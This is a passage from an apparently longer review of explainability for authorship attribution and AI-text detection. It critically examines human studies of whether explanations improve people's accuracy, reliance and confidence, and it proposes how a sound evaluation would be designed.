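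A laboratory could use the corrected score more cautiously than its designers do by reporting a verdict only when the readable score alone, with its own tuned threshold, gives the same answer. The network could then block a verdict based on the readable features but could not produce one by itself. The laboratory would have to withhold a verdict on the mirror passages if Gram2vec rejected them, and on many other pairs that LUAR classifies correctly, so most of the gain in accuracy might disappear.

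The other approach is to shrink the correction by finding out what it responds to and adding countable features that capture it. Simply adding ELFEN's features to Gram2vec barely improved its scores, and when both used the correction, the combination did no better than Gram2vec alone.

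## Do these explanations help people judge who wrote a text?

Researchers can also evaluate an explanation by giving it to people and measuring whether they make better decisions. An unfaithful explanation might still help by drawing attention to a real habit that two texts share, and a faithful one might be too long to use. Researchers have run few such studies on authorship, and most were small. Explanations usually increased people's confidence but rarely their accuracy. The clearest improvement came from explanations trained on people's decisions.

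### Do the descriptions fit the texts?

Alshomary and colleagues tested whether people find their cluster descriptions accurate. For each of 40 new forum posts, they took five style features from the cluster nearest to the post's vector and five from the most distant cluster. Three raters saw all ten features in random order and scored each one 1 if it did not apply to the post, 2 if it applied in places and 3 if it applied often.

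Features from the nearest cluster averaged 2.41 points, and features from the most distant one averaged 2.10. The nearest cluster's features had the higher average for 72% of the posts, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the descriptions contain some information about new texts. But the difference is only 0.31 on a scale that spans two points, and even the most distant cluster's features applied in places on average. Many features, such as "tone is friendly", are general enough to fit a large share of forum posts. The most distant cluster is also the easiest comparison. To distinguish similar authors, a description would also have to fit better than those of neighbouring clusters.

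These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Finding the author with and without explanations

In a second study by Alshomary and colleagues, four annotators read a post and tried to pick its author from three candidates, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.33. In half of the 40 tasks, the annotators also had style descriptions based on the nearest clusters. The table covers only the tasks that the model itself got right.

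| Annotator | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The annotators' average accuracy was 20 points higher with explanations, but this is weak evidence that the explanations helped. The figures match fractions such as 3/7, 5/7 and 5/6, so each one probably comes from six or seven tasks. If so, the annotators got 16 of 28 tasks right without explanations and 20 of 26 with them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. The tasks with explanations were also different from those without, and may have been easier.

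The model was wrong on about a fifth of the tasks, and the annotators failed on those tasks both with and without explanations. If they got none of them right, their accuracy over all tasks was about 0.46 without explanations and 0.62 with them. Someone who copied the model's answers would have scored about 0.80.

The explanations may have helped mainly by revealing the model's answer. Posts with similar vectors tend to have the same nearest clusters, so they get similar descriptions. An annotator could choose the candidate whose description most resembled the mystery post's, without checking the texts for any of the features, and would then make the same correct and incorrect choices as the model.

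Agreement between annotators also rose, from 0.03 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of tasks on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Alshomary and colleagues conclude that the explanations influenced the annotators' decisions. That is probably true, but kappa does not measure whether the decisions were correct.

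Suppose two annotators ignore the texts, and each follows a hint in two thirds of the tasks and guesses in the rest. Both follow the hint in 4/9 of the tasks and always agree on those. They agree by chance in a third of the others, so $p_o$ is 0.63. With three equally common answers, $p_e$ is 0.33 and kappa is 0.44, even if every hint points to the wrong author. This is almost exactly the value in the study.

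### Help or persuasion

The same problem can affect accuracy. Suppose a person has to accept or reject a model's verdicts. Let $r$ be the share of verdicts that are right, $a$ the chance that the person accepts a right verdict, and $b$ the chance that the person accepts a wrong one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)(1-b)$$

Over-reliance means accepting wrong verdicts because a machine produced them. If a study reports only overall accuracy, readers can mistake over-reliance for better judgement. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time, and a person accepts 70% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, the person's accuracy is 68%. If an explanation raises these acceptance rates to 85% and 60%, accuracy rises to 76%. But the person has become slightly worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 30 points to 25.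 Accepting every verdict would give an accuracy of 80%.

In their study of IXAM, the interactive map tool, Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues asked three graduate students to accept or reject the model's verdicts. Each student did ten tasks, five with fixed cluster descriptions and five with IXAM. In each set of five, the model was right three times and wrong twice. The students judged 13 of 15 verdicts correctly with each system.

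The students' confidence did differ. With IXAM, it averaged 4.9 out of 5 when the model was right and 3.2 when it was wrong. With the fixed descriptions, it averaged 4.2 and 4.3. Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues take the drop with IXAM as a good sign, because an explanation of a wrong verdict should make less sense. However, the students were rating confidence in their own decisions, and someone who correctly rejects a wrong verdict ought to be confident. One student who saw the fixed descriptions judged all five verdicts correctly and reported full confidence when rejecting the two wrong ones.

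The students always used IXAM second, after one of its creators had demonstrated it, so practice may have affected the results. No student worked without explanations, so the study can't show whether either system is better than just reading the texts. IXAM did make the students more consistent on another measure of agreement. The features they considered relevant overlapped by 38% with IXAM, against 3% with the fixed descriptions.

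### A controlled study of reliance

Bao, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Author?*, ran a larger study with 95 online participants. In each of ten trials, a participant read a mystery passage and one passage by each of two candidates. All three passages came from the same document, so topic gave little help in identifying the author. The participant chose a candidate, then saw a language model's verdict and could change their answer. The verdict was wrong in five trials, so accepting every verdict would give 50% accuracy. To benefit from the model, participants had to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

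One group saw only the verdict. Another also saw a rationale, a written comparison of the passages' styles. A third saw the mystery passage rewritten in each candidate's style, on the assumption that the rewrite in the true author's style should need fewer changes. The last group saw both the rationale and the rewrites.

No type of explanation improved participants' overall accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly when the verdict was right and fell when it was wrong, clearly so in the group that saw both explanations. Confidence rose in every group, whether the verdict was right or wrong, and rose most in the groups that read rationales. Bao and colleagues also measured how often participants corrected a wrong answer after a right verdict, and how often they kept a right answer despite a wrong verdict.

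| What participants saw | Corrected a wrong answer | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.108 | 0.467 |
| Verdict and rationale | 0.142 | 0.492 |
| Verdict and rewrites | 0.125 | 0.542 |
| Verdict, rationale and rewrites | 0.157 | 0.322 |

The paper defines these scores inconsistently. Its text describes the "kept" score as a share of the trials where the participant began with the right answer, but its formula divides by all trials with a wrong verdict. The formula fits the numbers better, because under the text's definition people who saw only the verdict would have abandoned 53% of their right answers but corrected only 11% of their wrong ones. If the formula is correct, people who saw both explanations ended up with the right author in only about a third of the trials where the model was wrong. The scores would also depend on how well each group did before seeing the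 verdict, so small differences between groups would mean little.

People who saw both explanations also reported the largest drop in mental effort. Bao and colleagues suggest that the combination gave them a false sense of trust, while a single explanation left people more aware of the ambiguity.

The wrong verdicts in this study may have been unusually convincing. Bao and colleagues kept only the cases where the language model chose the same author from the rationales as from the rewrites, so for each wrong verdict, both kinds of explanation had already led the model to the wrong author. Written comparisons of style also seem to lose information. In a preliminary test on 60 sampled cases, the same model was right 92% of the time when asked directly and 57% when it worked from its own written comparisons.

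Explanations have helped people more in some other tasks. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites several studies in which explanations raised accuracy or helped people rely on a system appropriately, although the findings conflict on which kind of explanation works best. Authorship may be harder to judge because a reader who finds the habit described in an explanation in both texts still can't tell how unusual it is.

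### Explanations trained on people's decisions

In the largest study, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), 1,277 people made 14,789 judgements about whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The texts were Reddit posts from before ChatGPT's release and GPT-5.4's versions of such posts. Participants never saw a verdict. Most groups saw a short list of things to look for, such as "informal emotive language", and one group saw only the text.

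People who saw only the text were right 50.2% of the time. Explanations from the researchers' method raised this to 63.8%. Explanations from five other methods raised it only to between 51.2% and 55.2%, even though one of those methods was trained on the explanations people preferred.

To build it, they collected 21,263 decisions from other participants and trained a small network to predict how likely a person was to decide correctly, given a text and an explanation. They then trained a language model to write explanations that this network scored highly.

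These explanations probably helped by hinting at the answer. For AI-written texts, 81% of the new method's explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with fewer than 40% of the other methods' explanations. Such hints are useful as long as the model is right more often than its readers, but the training included no check on whether the model had relied on the features it mentioned. The overall accuracy also doesn't show how accurate people were when the hint was wrong.

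### Can people predict what the model will do?

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its outputs. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested this with 36 people who had a background in computer science. The participants studied an AI-text detector's verdicts on one set of documents and predicted its verdicts on another. They then saw explanations of the verdicts on the first set and predicted the verdicts on the second set again. Each participant saw explanations from LIME, SHAP or Anchor, which produces if-then rules.

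| Explanation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "I understand why" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 3.06 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 2.57 |

Only the change for LIME was statistically significant, and it was a decline, yet users rated LIME the most useful. LIME also did badly on a test of faithfulness, in which Schoenegger and colleagues mixed sentences from human and AI documents. They checked whether the word an explanation ranked highest came from the kind of document the detector predicted. It did for 69% of SHAP's explanations and 55% of LIME's, compared with 57% for random importance scores.

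Predicting the answer to a changed input is a stricter test. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. With GPT-4's explanation, their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help, but the gain is only 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

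*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with language models as the predictors. Training a model to explain itself helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because its explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

### What experts trust

Expertise may not keep people from being misled by an unfaithful explanation. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, asked 22 computer science students and 22 doctors whether they would recommend various image classifiers, on a scale from −2 to 2. The researchers invented explanations that highlighted parts of an image, and gave each an invented faithfulness score. The highlighted parts either matched what an expert would look at or did not, and the score was either very high or very low.

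The doctors served as experts on chest X-rays, and participants whom Han and colleagues had taught what to look for served as experts on butterfly pictures. Experts' trust rose by about 1 to 1.8 points when the highlighted parts matched their knowledge, but a high faithfulness score made no statistically significant difference. Laypeople's trust tended to rise with the faithfulness score, though only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant.

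The experts ignored the score even though it was printed beside the picture, and users of authorship tools don't get such a score. If the result carries over to texts, a philologist who knows the history of the spelling "ae" would trust an explanation that cites that spelling, whether or not the classifier had used it.

### What a sound study would measure

A sound study would report separately how often people accept the model's correct verdicts and how often they reject its wrong ones. It would compare people who see only the texts, people who also see the verdict, and people who see the texts, the verdict and an explanation. A fourth group should see the verdict with an explanation taken from a different pair of texts, to measure how much people are swayed by being given any explanation, even an irrelevant one.

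Such a study would have to be larger than the authorship studies so far. An 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in how often people reject wrong verdicts requires about 390 judgements of wrong verdicts per group, and more if each person makes several. Bao and colleagues had about 120 per group, enough to detect a difference of about 18 points.

The study should also test whether people can predict the model's response to an edited text. For the espresso reviews, participants would read that the match depends on missing commas. They would then see one review with commas added and another with its topic changed, and predict what happens to each score. Running the model on the edited reviews would give the correct answers. Since that explanation was unfaithful, its readers should do worse than people who had no explanation. Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest extending IXAM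 by editing texts and rerunning the model, and asking users to predict the result first would make this a test of understanding.

Forensic work on authorship assumes that each person uses language distinctively and that the distinctive features recur reliably across that person's texts (*Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, 2025). An explanation that lists shared features supports neither assumption. A court would also need to know how common those features are among other writers, how much they vary within one writer's texts, and how often the system errs on similar material.

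Forensic scientists can express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio, such as the factor of 56 for two comments from the same subreddit. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) combines readable and neural systems to estimate these ratios. A study with judges and jurors could test whether an explanation brings the weight they give the evidence closer to the ratio or just makes them more certain.

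Setzu and colleagues conclude that the tools they tried need more work before they can fit into scholars' routines. A philologist can spend weeks on one disputed letter, so an explanation can take time to read, but it must point to particular passages that the philologist can check against manuscripts and other editions. Researchers could test whether explanations meet this need by giving scholars a classifier that relies on a modern editor's spelling, without telling them, and counting how many discover the problem from the explanations.
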